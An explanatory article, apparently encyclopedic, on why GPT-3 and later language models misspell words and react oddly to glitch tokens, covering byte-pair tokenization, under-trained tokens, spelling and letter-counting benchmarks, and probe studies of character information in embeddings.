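# Spelling errors and glitch tokens in GPT-3 and later language models

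## Tokens, embeddings and the two failures

Language models such as GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, read and write text in chunks called tokens. A token can be a whole word, a piece of a word, a punctuation mark or a single byte. The model receives each token as a number from a fixed list, called its vocabulary, and never receives the letters. Two kinds of error are associated with this design. Models misspell ordinary words, and they respond bizarrely to certain tokens, which researchers call glitch tokens.

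In *The “spelling miracle”*, Watkins (2023) asked davinci-instruct-beta, a version of GPT-3 tuned to follow instructions, to spell single tokens in hyphenated capital letters. It spelled " Philippine" as P-I-L-I-P-P-I-N-E and " align" as A-L-I-N-E. Earlier that year, in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) asked ChatGPT to repeat the string " SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username with a space in front, and it answered "distribute".

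A-L-I-N-E is a spelling mistake a child might make, but "distribute" is not a misspelling of anything in the prompt. It was not a random error either. The Twitter thread *What are some of your favourite language model tokens?* (2023) reports that ChatGPT and the related model text-davinci-003 gave "distribute" very reliably, while the older text-davinci-002 gave "disperse" just as reliably. OpenAI seems to have patched ChatGPT by mid-February 2023, but Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchPatch*, cite reports of glitch tokens in the later models GPT-5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6.

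### From text to the next token

A program called the tokenizer first cuts the prompt into tokens and replaces each one with its number. GPT-2 and GPT-3 share a vocabulary of 50,257 entries, numbered from 0; " SolidGoldMagikarp", with its leading space, is number 43,453. The model uses each number to look up a row in a table of learned vectors, and works only with vectors from then on. The row is the token's input embedding, a list of 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2.

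The layers of the network combine the vectors of all the tokens in the prompt and produce, at the last position, a single vector $h$, the final state. Every vocabulary entry $i$ also has an output embedding $u_i$, and the model scores the entry as a candidate for the next token by multiplying the two vectors:

$$s_i = u_i \cdot h, \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

The right-hand formula turns the 50,257 scores into probabilities. At temperature 0, the setting Watkins used for his spelling test, the model outputs the most probable token. The tokenizer turns that token's number back into text, and the computation starts again with the new token added to the prompt.

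Some models tie their embeddings, meaning that they use one table for both jobs, so $u_i$ is the input embedding of token $i$. Commenters on *solidgoldmagikarp plus prompt generation*, the copy of the 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that GPT-2 ties its embeddings but GPT-J, an open model with the same tokenizer, does not. One of them believed that GPT-3 does not either. *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023) notes that OpenAI had not made GPT-3's embeddings public, so outsiders could not check this directly.

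Researchers could measure vectors in GPT-2 and GPT-J, but the strangest behaviour came from GPT-3. Training that changes a token's predicted probability also changes its input vector if the embeddings are tied, but not necessarily if they are untied. Measurements of GPT-2's vectors are therefore weak evidence about GPT-3's.

### Where the letters go

GPT-3 receives the word " mayonnaise" as [743, 6415, 786], three positions in its vocabulary list. These numbers don't encode the word's spelling, such as the double n or the final e. The corresponding rows of the embedding table contain spelling information only if training has somehow put it there.

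*Character-Aware Models Improve Visual Text Rendering* (Liu, Garrette and colleagues, 2022) calls a model of this type character-blind because it gets no direct signal about the characters in its input. A character-aware model such as ByT5 reads raw bytes instead, which makes it slower to train and use. "Blind" is a slight exaggeration, because a tokenizer breaks rare strings into short pieces, or even single characters. But it often keeps common words whole. In the paper's test, 87% of the most frequent 1% of English words were single tokens for T5, a character-blind Google model, so even very common words may give a model no direct information about their letters.

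The token " cheese" is number 9891. Its correct spelling, C-H-E-E-S-E, is the sequence [34, 12, 39, 12, 36, 12, 36, 12, 50, 12, 36], in which 12 is the hyphen. To spell the word, the model has to produce these eleven numbers from 9891, and no rule of arithmetic connects them. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, noted that a token covers about 0.7 of a word on average, so character tasks require the model to work out the characters within each token.

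A model also has to learn the spelling of a single word many times, because the tokenizer splits its written forms differently, as Rabe, Clymo and Dong (2026) argue in *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*. They ran sixteen written forms of "strawberry" through GPT-4's tokenizer. The plain form is split into "str", "aw", "berry", but with an apostrophe in front it becomes "'s", "tr", "aw", "berry". Capitals change the split again. The sixteen forms use 22 different tokens between them, and "apple" has eleven entries of its own in the same vocabulary. Rabe and colleagues argue that this repetition wastes training but doesn't make learning to spell impossible. GPT-3 does spell many words correctly, so the spelling information must reach it by some indirect route.

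### How byte-pair encoding builds a vocabulary

Most language models get their vocabularies from byte-pair encoding (BPE), which began in 1994 as a data-compression method. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it so that a translation system with a limited vocabulary could build rare words from known pieces.

The procedure starts with single characters (or, in GPT-2 and its successors, single bytes) as the vocabulary. It counts every adjacent pair in the text, without crossing word boundaries, then merges the most frequent pair into a new unit and adds that unit to the vocabulary. It repeats these steps until it reaches a chosen number of merges.

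Suppose the text consists of the word xyz ten times, xy twice and ab three times. The starting vocabulary is x, y, z, a and b.

1. The pair x+y occurs 12 times, y+z 10 times and a+b 3 times. BPE merges x+y into "xy".
2. The text now reads "xy z" ten times, "xy" twice and "a b" three times. The pair xy+z leads with 10, so BPE adds "xyz".
3. Only a+b is left, with 3 occurrences, and BPE adds "ab".

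The resulting vocabulary has eight entries. When the finished tokenizer runs over the same text, it applies the merges in the order it learned them, so xyz becomes "xy z" and then "xyz", and the model receives only the final token. The tokenizer added "xy" to the vocabulary because it occurred 12 times, but 10 of those occurrences are now part of "xyz".

| Entry | Count when merged | Times the model receives it | Times it receives it if developers drop the pages with "xyz" |
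|---|---|---|---|
| xy | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| xyz | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| ab | 3 | 3 | 3 |

"xy" is an intermediate fragment, a token created as a step towards a longer one. BPE never removes such fragments from the vocabulary. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) formally defines the vocabulary as the base alphabet plus the product of every merge on the list. If the text had not contained xy as a separate word, "xy" would still be in the vocabulary but the model would never receive it, as is already the case with "z".

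As *Broken Tokens?* (2025) explains, BPE always turns the same text into the same token sequence. Other sequences could decode to "xyz", such as "xy" followed by "z", but ordinary encoding will not produce them. The model therefore sees a fragment like "xy" in training only where the longer merge into "xyz" does not apply.

Sennrich and colleagues had noticed the effect in 2015. A footnote in their paper mentions "safeguar", which had merged into "safeguard" everywhere it occurred in their training text. They met no such symbol at test time, but suggested reversing the merge if one appeared. They also kept infrequent units out of their network's vocabulary to remove noise such as characters from foreign alphabets. Later vocabularies kept many such units. Tang and colleagues trace one in Qwen3.8-27B, an open model from 2026, where "rastructure" is an intermediate step in building "Infrastructure".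 GPT-2's vocabulary contains both "GoldMagikarp" and " SolidGoldMagikarp", which are among the anomalous tokens that Rumbelow and Watkins collected.

### One text for the tokenizer, another for the model

The last column of the table describes a different accident from the one that produces leftover tokens. The string "xyz" was frequent in the tokenizer's training text, but the model was then trained on text that didn't contain it.

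This can happen because developers build the tokenizer first, freeze it, and train the model afterwards, often on different data. They also reuse tokenizers: GPT-3 and GPT-J both use GPT-2's vocabulary. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024), a study of under-trained tokens across many models, attributes glitch tokens to this disconnect between making the tokenizer and training the model. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) similarly explains that a string can be common enough in the tokenizer's data to get an entry, but too rare in the model's training data for that entry to acquire a meaningful embedding.

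This explanation began as a guess about GPT-3. Rumbelow and Watkins saw that many of their anomalous tokens looked as if they had been scraped from online shops, Reddit threads and game logs, and supposed that OpenAI had removed such material from the training text. They called their explanation possible and partial. The strings fit it well, though their appearance cannot show how often they occurred in the training text.

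### Under-trained, glitch and headless tokens

An under-trained token is a vocabulary entry that appeared rarely or never in the model's training text. If it never appeared, it is also called untrained. Only a count over the training data can confirm either label. Outsiders have no such count for GPT-3 and have to infer this from indirect evidence.

A glitch token is one that the model fails to repeat, or that makes it answer as if the prompt had contained something else. The failure can be subtle. In an example from Tang and colleagues, a model describes an icon library when the prompt says "fort awesome", but a fort-building game when it says "fortawesome", which is a glitch token. Under-training is the leading explanation for glitches, but it should not be part of the definition, because a token with very few occurrences in the training data might still pass a repetition test, and a token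 might fail for some other reason.

Headless tokens, Watkins's name for vocabulary entries that are the tail of a familiar word, show why it is useful to keep the terms distinct. Asked to repeat "ignty", ChatGPT gave "sovereignty"; for "ysics" it gave "physics", and for "bsite" it gave "website". Similarly, asked to spell "pected", GPT-3 began E-X-P-E-C-T. These answers are wrong, but it is easy to see where they come from. Rumbelow and Watkins sorted the 374 tokens that remained after their screening into about 133 "truly weird" ones and 241 "merely confused" ones, and the confused ones were often word parts of this type.

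The model has evidently learned which word "ignty" belongs to, plausibly from the shifting token boundaries that Rabe and colleagues describe. When a capital letter or a stray mark changes how the tokenizer divides a word, the end of the word can reach the model as a separate token, right after the rest of the word. If so, the model learned a good deal during training about the token in that position and almost nothing about the token alone. A token can also fit more than one label. "rastructure" is headless by its form, an intermediate fragment by its origin, and a glitch token by the tests that Tang and colleagues ran. Whether it is also under-trained depends on how often Qwen's training text contained it outside the longer token.

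Repetition and spelling tests help distinguish anomalies caused by too little training from those caused by not seeing letters. To repeat a token, a model only has to output the token ID it received. This doesn't require knowing the letters, so character-blindness cannot explain the reply "distribute". In a spelling test, a model can fail on a word it has seen millions of times, as GPT-3 did with " align", and it can fail on an under-trained token for both reasons at once.

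Published counts of glitch tokens often mix the two failures. Rumbelow and Watkins screened tokens by repetition and found 374 glitch tokens among GPT-3's 50,257, less than 1%. Tang and colleagues test every vocabulary entry on three tasks (repeat the token, spell it, count its characters) and label it a glitch token if the model fails any of them. They count 22,026 glitch tokens in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, or 17% of its vocabulary, and 12% of the vocabulary in Qwen3.8-27B. The models and prompts also differ, so the definition may not explain the whole gap. But under the three-task rule, " align" counts as a glitch token if a model repeats it perfectly and spells it A-L-I-N-E, even though there is no reason to think the token had too little training.

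## Spelling tests on GPT-3 and later models

Liu and colleagues wanted to know why image generators garble the words on signs and postage stamps, so they first tested the language models that process the generators' prompts. In their benchmark, WikiSpell, a model receives a word from Wiktionary and must output it with a space between the characters. Only an exact match counts. They drew 1,000 English test words from each of five frequency bands, from the most common 1% of words to the rarest half.

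T5 and ByT5, which reads text as bytes, were fine-tuned before the test on words that were not in it. PaLM, a much larger Google model that does not see individual characters, was not fine-tuned and was given only 20 examples in its prompt.

| Model | Parameters | Most common 1% of words | Rarest half |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Base | 250 million | 36% | 75% |
| T5-XXL | 11 billion | 68% | 90% |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 84% | 69% |
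| PaLM | 62 billion | 99% | 97% |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 100% | 99% |
| ByT5-Base | 300 million | 99% | 100% |

The three PaLM rows are the best evidence that model size affects spelling, because these models took the same test under the same conditions. Liu and colleagues called the near-perfect scores the "spelling miracle", since a character-blind model has to infer a token's spelling from the contexts in which the token appears. They put the threshold at over 100 billion parameters, but it seems to be lower, because the 62-billion-parameter version already scored between 97% and 99% in every band in their test.

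They also concluded that the ability doesn't carry over well to other languages. The largest PaLM's scores support this for Thai (63%) and, to a lesser degree, Arabic (89%), but it scored 96% or more in Chinese, Finnish, Korean and Russian.

T5 did worst on the most common words, most of which are single tokens in its vocabulary. Fine-tuning all of T5-XXL, rather than only the part that generates the answer, raised its score on rare words from 65% to 90%, but on the most common words only from 66% to 68%. Fine-tuning can teach the spelling of a rare word's pieces because they also appear in other words, but a single-token word held out for the test never appears in fine-tuning. The smallest PaLM model did best on the most common words, so T5's weakness on them does not extend to all character-blind models.

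### The test of davinci-instruct-beta

*The “spelling miracle”* describes Watkins's test of how well davinci-instruct-beta spells tokens rather than words. The prompt gave one worked example, stating that " table" spelled in hyphenated capitals is T-A-B-L-E, then began the same statement about the token under test for the model to complete. Watkins ran it at temperature 0, using only tokens made of Roman letters, with or without a leading space. The model correctly spelled 420 tokens in a random batch of 500 (84%), and about 85% in a run over some 30,000 tokens, about 60% of the vocabulary.

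These figures aren't comparable with WikiSpell's. Many GPT-3 tokens are fragments such as "cerned", which no dictionary lists and which people seldom spell out.

Temperature 0 also hides how close each choice was. Watkins describes a GPT model's spelling as a tree with up to 27 branches at every point, one for each letter and one for stopping. The test follows only the most likely branch, so the result is the same whether the right letter was a close second or had no probability. Watkins built a tool called SpellGPT that also displays the less likely options.

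### What the misspellings suggest

Watkins provisionally sorted the 80 misspellings from the batch into overlapping types. For example, he lists M-O-H-A-M-E-D for " Mohammed" as a phonetic error, but it also leaves out a letter and is a common way to spell the name.

In some errors the model spells the beginning and end of a word correctly but gets the middle wrong. It spelled " manslaughter" as M-A-N-S-T-E-R-D-E-R and " justices" as J-U-D-I-C-E-S. Watkins suspects that models learn the beginnings and ends of words separately, perhaps beginnings from alphabetical lists and ends from rhymes, neither of which would reveal much about the middle. The misspellings are consistent with this guess but cannot confirm it.

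Missing letters also tend to come from inside the word, as in S-E-D-M-E-N-T for " sediment" and V-O-L-U-N-T-E-E-S for " Volunteers". Sometimes several letters in a row are missing, as in A-C-T-I-O-N for " activation". Since "action" is a common word, the model may have produced a familiar sequence instead of dropping letters at random.

Hiraoka and Inui (2025) found independent evidence that models spell the beginnings of words more accurately. In *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, they gave four open models of roughly 7 billion parameters three examples, then asked them to spell single tokens of five or more lowercase letters. Every model got the first letter right more than 94% of the time, and accuracy then declined but stayed above 70% through the fifth letter. They reported accuracy only by position from the front, so their figures don't show whether it recovers at the end of a word,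 as Watkins's examples suggest it would.

GPT-3 often spelled headless tokens, which lack the start of a word, as the whole word, as it did with "pected". It began "cerned" with C-O-N-C-E-R and "earance" with A-P-P-E-A-R-A. Both spellings are cut off because Watkins's code stops after as many letters as the token has. Without that limit, GPT-3 spells "earance" as APPEARANCE. A headless token can therefore count as a failure even when the model can spell the full word.

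Other errors resemble words with a related meaning. " physicists" came out as P-H-Y-S-I-C-I-A-N-S and " justification" as J-U-D-G-E-M-E-N-T. Liu and colleagues found a similar problem in image generators that used T5 to encode the prompt, which sometimes rendered "fought" as "fighted". On 23 irregular verbs, T5-based generators wrongly added "-ed" in 11% of the images, while those with byte-level input never did. A character-blind model seems to infer a word's letters partly from its meaning and grammar, which leads to errors when the word is irregular or close in meaning to another.

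The largest group on Watkins's list is the 20 misspellings he judged phonetically plausible. They include A-L-I-N-E, as well as D-I-A-B-E-T-I-S for " diabetes" and L-E-T-T-E-N-A-N-T for " Lieutenant". He found these the most intriguing because GPT-3 was never exposed to spoken words, and he did not explain how they arose. He also warned that the category is fuzzy, because a reader with a flexible idea of accents can find almost any spelling plausible.

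A text-only model can learn about sound indirectly, because people who misspell a word usually write what they hear, and the web is full of their misspellings. Liu and colleagues list typos and pronunciation guides among the possible sources of spelling knowledge. Their T5-based image generators also made sound-alike errors, such as "accomidate" for "accommodate". These errors make it likely that the models learned partly from text about pronunciation or text shaped by it, but they don't show which.

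Some misspellings contain the right letters in the wrong order or number. " Thrones" became T-H-O-R-N-E-S, "Irish" became I-R-S-H-I, and "ience" became I-N-C-E-N. Watkins connects these errors with probes of GPT-J's embeddings. The probes detect whether a letter occurs in a token, but not where or how many times. If GPT-3 holds similar information, that information could identify a token's letters without determining their arrangement.

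### The influence of the prompt

Some of the 80 errors came from the worked example. Watkins reran several tokens with " table" replaced by "wings" or "crush":

| Token | After T-A-B-L-E | After W-I-N-G-S | After C-R-U-S-H |
|---|---|---|---|
| " Taliban" | T-A-B-L-A-N-I | correct | correct |
| "ktop" | T-A-B-L | T-A-P-O | T-A-P-O |
| " fingertips" | T-I-N-G-L-E-S | F-I-N-G-E-T-S | F-I-N-G-E-N-T-I-N-S |

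On " Taliban", the model correctly starts with T-A, then apparently copies the B and L from a spelling in the prompt that also starts with T-A. It then has to finish a word it has already misspelled. Watkins found 27 tokens, mostly headless, that GPT-3 started to spell as T-A-B-L-E.

A misspelling under one prompt doesn't prove that the model lacks the spelling. GPT-3 plainly had the spelling of " Taliban". It failed to spell " fingertips" after all three examples, which is much better evidence that a spelling is missing. The 84% is GPT-3's result with one particular prompt, and Watkins expected better prompting to raise it considerably.

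A model can also spell a word correctly from memory. Web pages sometimes spell words out with dashes or spaces, and a model trained on C-H-E-E-S-E can reproduce that string without inferring the letters from the token " cheese". WikiSpell doesn't rule this out, because its test words were kept out of the fine-tuning data but not out of the web text used for pretraining. A success rate therefore mixes recalled and inferred spellings in unknown proportions.

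The errors are better evidence on this point, because GPT-3 is unlikely to have read M-A-N-S-T-E-R-D-E-R anywhere. It must have assembled at least some spellings from partial knowledge.

### Reciting a spelling and using it

A model that recites spellings perfectly may still be unable to use them in other tasks. When asked to spell "language", a model can write one letter at a time, using the letters it has already written to produce the next. If it is asked for only the fifth letter, it has to work out that letter from the token without writing the earlier ones first.

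LLaMA3-8B, the best speller among the four models Hiraoka and Inui tested, spelled 94.41% of its tokens without a mistake. Earlier studies had found that models often fail to name the letter at a given position, and Hiraoka and Inui call the gap between these two abilities a paradox. Amber, a model of similar size with 6.7 billion parameters, spelled only 58.86% of its tokens correctly. Each model spelled tokens from its own vocabulary, so the two models' scores are not strictly comparable, but a difference this large suggests that parameter count does not fully explain spelling ability.

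Edman, Schmid and Fraser (2024), in *CUTE*, built a benchmark around the same distinction. Earlier tests such as LMentry included easier tasks, for instance naming a word's first or last letter. Edman and colleagues thought this too weak, since alliteration and acronyms in ordinary text can give away first letters. Most of the CUTE tasks require every letter of the word:

- spell a word with spaces between the letters, or join spaced letters into a word;
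- say whether a word contains a given letter;
- choose which of two words is closer in spelling to a third;
- insert a letter after every occurrence of another, delete a letter, replace one letter by another, or swap two.

The study used the 1,000 most frequent suitable words, put four examples in each prompt, and tested open models of 7 to 132 billion parameters. Most tasks had a control in which the model manipulated whole words in a sentence instead of letters in a word. If a model can delete a word from a sentence but not a letter from a word, it understands the instruction and its difficulty is with letters.

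The models were very good at spelling words out and at assembling words from their letters. They did much worse at saying whether a word contains a given letter, even though they could list its letters. On judging similarity of spelling, where guessing gives 50%, all but Command-R+ and the Llama 3 models scored near or below chance. The largest gap between the word and letter versions of the manipulation tasks was 72.8 percentage points, for insertion by Command-R+, though the same model deleted letters correctly 72% of the time. Scoring was strict about format, so a model that separated letters with hyphens instead of spaces got no credit.

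Edman and colleagues then replaced the words with random strings of consonants, which tokenizers split into shorter pieces, averaging 1.6 characters per token compared with 5.4 for the real words. The models did at least as well on these strings as on real words in every task except joining letters into words. In that task, Llama3-70B sometimes added vowels, turning "c q n r w" into "conquer".

This is strong evidence that long tokens cause much of the difficulty. Random strings also prevent the model from relying on recall, since no web page spells them out. But they are split into short tokens, which leave the model with few hidden letters to infer. Common words hide more letters, but the model may have memorised their spellings. Neither test shows how much a model can infer about a long token that it has never seen spelled out.

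In 2024 Edman and colleagues predicted that a character-level model with instruction tuning would do well, but they knew of none to test. *Byte Language Models* (2026) has since reported CUTE scores that divide its main models into two groups. One group scores 99% or more on spelling, inserting letters and deleting letters. The other scores between 52% and 82% on spelling ordinary words, between 17% and 32% on inserting letters, and 99% or more on spelling random strings. Token-based models show the second pattern, so the groups presumably differ in whether their input is bytes or tokens.

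However, access to letters isn't always enough for a model to manipulate them. Rabe and colleagues trained two models of about 900 million parameters on the same text and added information about each token's bytes to the input embeddings of one. This raised accuracy from 12.6% to 27.4% at counting a given letter in a word, and from 10.3% to 16.2% at naming the letter at a given position. Both models scored zero at reversing a word, usually writing it forwards instead. Models this small may be too weak for the task, but the result shows that a model can gain information about letters and still lack the procedure for rearranging them.

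### Counting the letters of "strawberry"

In 2024, asking a model how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry" became the standard demonstration of the problem. Most models wrongly answered 2, according to *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024). Open and proprietary models also struggled in a test described in *LLM The Genius Paradox* (2024), which used 500 randomly chosen words and four kinds of question, including the length of the word and its number of distinct letters.

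*Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (2024) attributes letter-counting errors to difficulty with counting rather than to tokenization, the usual explanation. The models tested could recognise which letters a word contained, and the frequency of the word or its tokens made no significant difference to their errors. Errors increased with the length of the word and correlated most strongly with the number of letters that occur more than once. Most of the models could not count correctly in words where a letter appears more than twice.

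That argument is weaker than it looks, because failures on repeated letters could come from a model's spelling knowledge rather than its arithmetic. A model that had learned which letters a token contains, but not how many of each, would answer correctly about single letters and fail on repeated ones, which is the pattern in the data. GPT-3 made this kind of error when it spelled "ience" as I-N-C-E-N, using the right letters but repeating the N instead of the E.

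The *Primer* describes a remedy in which the user first asks for a list of the letters in "strawberry" and then asks how many r's the list contains. GPT-4 and GPT-4o then answer 3, which is further evidence that the problem is not purely one of counting. These models can evidently count to three when the letters are listed, but this is only one word, and they might well miscount the letters in longer words.

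Models that write out their reasoning before they answer can make such a list themselves. OpenAI's o1-preview, code-named "Strawberry" internally, correctly answered the original question after about 22 seconds.

By then the strawberry question was famous, which has made it a poor test. Text that discusses it usually gives the answer, so a newer model can answer correctly from memory without a better grasp of letters than its predecessor. Rabe and colleagues report that many models have improved on the standard wording, but that recent ones still make mistakes on small variants. Their examples, from November 2025, include ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini. The examples show that commercial models still made these errors in late 2025, but not how often.

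### Open models in 2026, with and without reasoning

*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) measured error rates in open models more systematically. It gave eight models of 2 to 32 billion parameters tasks with exact answers, at temperature 0 and with zero, one or four examples in the prompt. Each main task had two versions, one with English words and one with random strings of the same lengths.

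Some spelling tasks that the models of 2024 failed have become easy. Several models are close to perfect at saying whether a word contains a given letter. When asked for the number of characters in a string, with four examples and no written-out reasoning, the Qwen3.5 models scored 70% at 2 billion parameters, 88% at 9 billion and 96% at 27 billion. Total length is easier to estimate than the count of one repeated letter. Most models still have difficulty with edit distance, the smallest number of single-letter changes that turns one string into another. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, got 89% of these questions right with four examples, while no other model exceeded 43%.

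Larni and colleagues also compared models with and without "thinking" mode, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. On the length task without examples, thinking helped most where the models were weakest. It raised accuracy from 46.2% to 75% for English words of six or more tokens, and from 97.7% to 100% for words of a single token.

Thinking before answering doesn't always improve a model's score. Gemma4-31B did about equally well with and without thinking on the tasks it had nearly mastered. Qwen3.6-27B's score on recognising palindromes, with four examples in the prompt, fell from 95.2% to 88.6% when it was allowed to think. A long chain of steps lets a model inspect the letters one by one, but it also creates more chances to copy a letter wrongly or replace a correct first answer with a wrong one. Either error could explain the drop, and the scores alone aren't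 enough to tell which did.

The decline from one token to six or more seems to contradict the results for T5, which found single-token words the hardest. But words that take many tokens are also longer and rarer, and a model may have memorized the lengths of common words. Larni and colleagues attribute the errors to letters hidden inside tokens, and note that models did better on random strings than on English words at every token count the two share. However, the random strings are shorter at equal token counts. By their averages, four tokens hold about 13 letters of English but only about 8 letters of a random string. It is safer to compare English and random inputs without sorting them by token count, because their lengths in characters match in every task except the long-document one described below. Over all the tasks, the two kinds of input differed significantly in 25 of 197 comparisons,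 and the random ones were easier in 23 of the 25. This agrees with CUTE, though most of the comparisons showed no clear difference.

In the hardest task, a model must return the characters between two numbered positions in a document of 200 to 500 words. The English documents average 2,128 characters, so the model has to keep an exact count over hundreds of tokens of varying length. GPT-OSS-20B with thinking on had the best score with four examples, at 6.75%.

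## Probes and training experiments on where spelling knowledge comes from

Spelling tests measure only what a model writes. To find out where its knowledge of spelling comes from, researchers have used probes and have trained small models on altered text. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from a model's internal vectors.

### How a character probe works

A simple character probe answers one question, such as whether a token contains the letter K. The researcher takes the input embeddings of thousands of tokens from a finished model and labels each one yes or no. A small network $f$ then learns to predict the label of token $t$ from its embedding $e_t$ alone:

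$$P(t \text{ contains K}) = \sigma(f(e_t))$$

The function $\sigma$ turns the network's output into a probability. Training updates only the probe and leaves the embeddings fixed. If the probe also predicts correctly for tokens left out of its training, their embeddings probably contain information about letters.

A probe that does well on a spelling task may have learned it without any help from the embeddings. The usual control is to train the same probe on random vectors, one per token, which contain no information about spelling. In *What do tokens know about their characters and how do they know it?*, Kaushal and Mahowald (2022) trained a probe to tell from two embeddings whether one token, such as "ome", is part of another, such as "some". The probe reached an F1 of 86.56 with GPT-J's embeddings (F1 is a score out of 100 that counts both missed cases and false alarms) and 70.03 with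 random vectors. It did that well with random vectors because it could learn that some strings, like "en", occur inside many tokens. Only the difference of about 16.5 points is evidence about what GPT-J's embeddings contain.

Comparing against random vectors doesn't rule out every confound. A probe trained on "dogs" may spell "dog" correctly because the two embeddings are close together, so careful studies keep words related to the test words out of the training set. A probe can also do better than chance by detecting long tokens, since embeddings reflect token length and a ten-letter token is more likely to contain an E than a three-letter one. Sato and Sasano (2026), in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, corrected for this by giving tokens with and without the target letter the same distribution of lengths, and GPT-J's accuracy fell from 88.0% to 84.0%.

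### Letters and whole spellings in the embeddings

The most demanding probe, from Itzhak and Levy's *Models In a Spelling Bee* (2021), has to spell a whole token from its embedding alone, one character at a time. They trained it on 32,000 tokens from a model's vocabulary and tested it on 1,000 others, then repeated this with ten different splits. In a stricter version, they removed from the training set the 20 nearest neighbours of every test token and any token that shares a dictionary form with a test token.

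| Model | Spelled exactly | Spelled exactly, related tokens removed | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Base | 27.3% | 15.7% | 0% |
| RoBERTa-Large | 31.8% | 17.7% | 0% |
| GPT2-Medium | 32.9% | 16.5% | 0% |
| AraBERT-Large (Arabic) | 40.9% | 19.5% | 0% |

According to the paper's abstract, the probe spelled "up to a third of the vocabulary", but about half of that depends on related words in its training set. Without those words, it still spelled about 16% of tokens correctly, while the control spelled none. Many of the probe's wrong answers were partly right, such as "Rob" for " Rhod", "Lowing" for " Looking" and "Syptanc" for " Psychic".

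A low score on this probe is weak evidence that spelling information is missing. Itzhak and Levy also ran the probe on CharacterBERT, a model that computes its word vectors from characters. Those vectors should contain a lot of spelling information, yet the probe spelled only 28.2% of whole words from them, and 12.9% with related words removed. RoBERTa-Base, which never receives the characters, scored 43.0% and 9.9% on the same kind of test.

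Kaushal and Mahowald tested something much simpler, whether a given letter occurs anywhere in a token. They trained 26 probes on GPT-J's embeddings, one for each letter. Their headline result is an F1 of 93.7 for GPT-J, against 48.4 for random vectors. Later authors often report the GPT-J score as an accuracy of about 94%.

That figure is probably too high. The same paper gives F1 scores of between 83 and 86 for the vowels A, E, O and U, and over 93 only for the easiest letters, such as J, Q and Z, so the average cannot be 93.7. Sato and Sasano concluded that the headline figures are the scores for the letter Z alone. In their own tests, GPT-J scored the 88.0% mentioned above. With lengths matched, GPT-J scored 84.0% and GPT-2 scored 75.5%. Guessing would give 50%. GPT-J's embeddings therefore hold a lot of information about letters, but a probe still gets roughly one question in seven wrong.

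Even 26 correct answers would not spell a word, since "tea", "eat" and "teat" all contain the same three letters.

### Directions for letters in GPT-J

A probe can find information that the model never uses. To test whether the model uses it, one has to change the information and see whether the model's answers change too. Watkins and Bloom did this in *Linear encoding of character-level information in GPT-J token embeddings*, using a simpler, linear probe. A linear probe multiplies each of the embedding's 4,096 numbers by a weight and adds up the results. The weights form a vector $w$ the same size as the embedding, so they define a direction in the embedding space. The more closely a token's embedding points in that direction, the higher the probe's score for the letter being in the token.

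Watkins and Bloom found that linear probes detected letters nearly as well as Kaushal and Mahowald's larger networks. GPT-J itself did much worse when prompted to answer in a single token whether a word contains a given letter. It tended to answer "Y" to everything, even for words it could spell. Watkins and Bloom therefore switched to first letters, which GPT-J can name in one step.

Watkins and Bloom trained 26 new probes to predict a token's first letter, choosing the letter whose probe direction was closest to the token's embedding. This was correct for about 98.7% of tokens, while GPT-J, when prompted, named the right letter for about 96.7%. The probe scores may slightly overstate the method's accuracy, since Watkins and Bloom calculated them over all 46,893 alphabetic tokens, including those they had trained the probes on.

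They then edited the embeddings. For " peace", for example, they removed the part of the vector that points in the P direction, put the edited vector into the prompt, and asked GPT-J for the first letter. GPT-J still answered correctly for about 94.5% of tokens. When they instead reflected the vector, so that it pointed away from P as strongly as it had originally pointed towards it, GPT-J got 25.2% of first letters wrong. Of these wrong answers, 91% were other letters in the same token, most often the second. A later post, *Mapping the semantic void*, reports that subtracting the direction, suitably scaled, can reliably change GPT-J's answer.

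This is good evidence that GPT-J uses these directions. When the model no longer gave the first letter, it usually gave another of the token's letters, so the edit had not just made the token unreadable. But GPT-J must also have some other way to get the first letter from the embedding. After the reflection, choosing the closest of the 26 directions gives the wrong letter for 97.5% of tokens, while GPT-J still named the right one for about three quarters of tokens.

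### Embeddings or later layers

Hiraoka and Inui argue that embeddings do not fully encode a token's characters and that later layers have to reconstruct them. They trained separate probes to identify each of a token's first five letters in the four open models whose spelling they had tested. The probe for the first letter was right more than 80% of the time on embeddings from LLaMA3-8B, Gemma-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, but accuracy fell at each later position. Accuracy for Amber was much lower even on the first letter.

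They then probed successive layers of the network while the model was spelling. For example, the probe had to predict the K in "token" from the model's internal state just after it had written "t o". Accuracy was moderate in the early layers, dropped in the middle, then rose sharply at what the paper calls a "breakthrough" layer, a little under halfway up in LLaMA3-8B. The probes were almost perfect at every position in the highest layers.

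The results disagree with the earlier studies partly because the probes tested different things. Kaushal and Mahowald's probes only had to detect whether a letter appeared anywhere in the token, and they detected a first letter about as easily as a second one (95.2% against 94.5%). An embedding could record that a token contains an N but not that the N comes fifth, and it would then do well on Kaushal and Mahowald's test and badly on Hiraoka and Inui's.

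The comparison between layers is also uneven. A probe on a later layer uses a state computed after the model has written the preceding letters, and letters such as "t o" already narrow down what comes next. A probe on the embedding doesn't have this information. Near the top of the network, the state is also about to become the model's output, so a probe that finds the next letter there is more or less reading the answer. Any model that spells well should therefore give a high score there.

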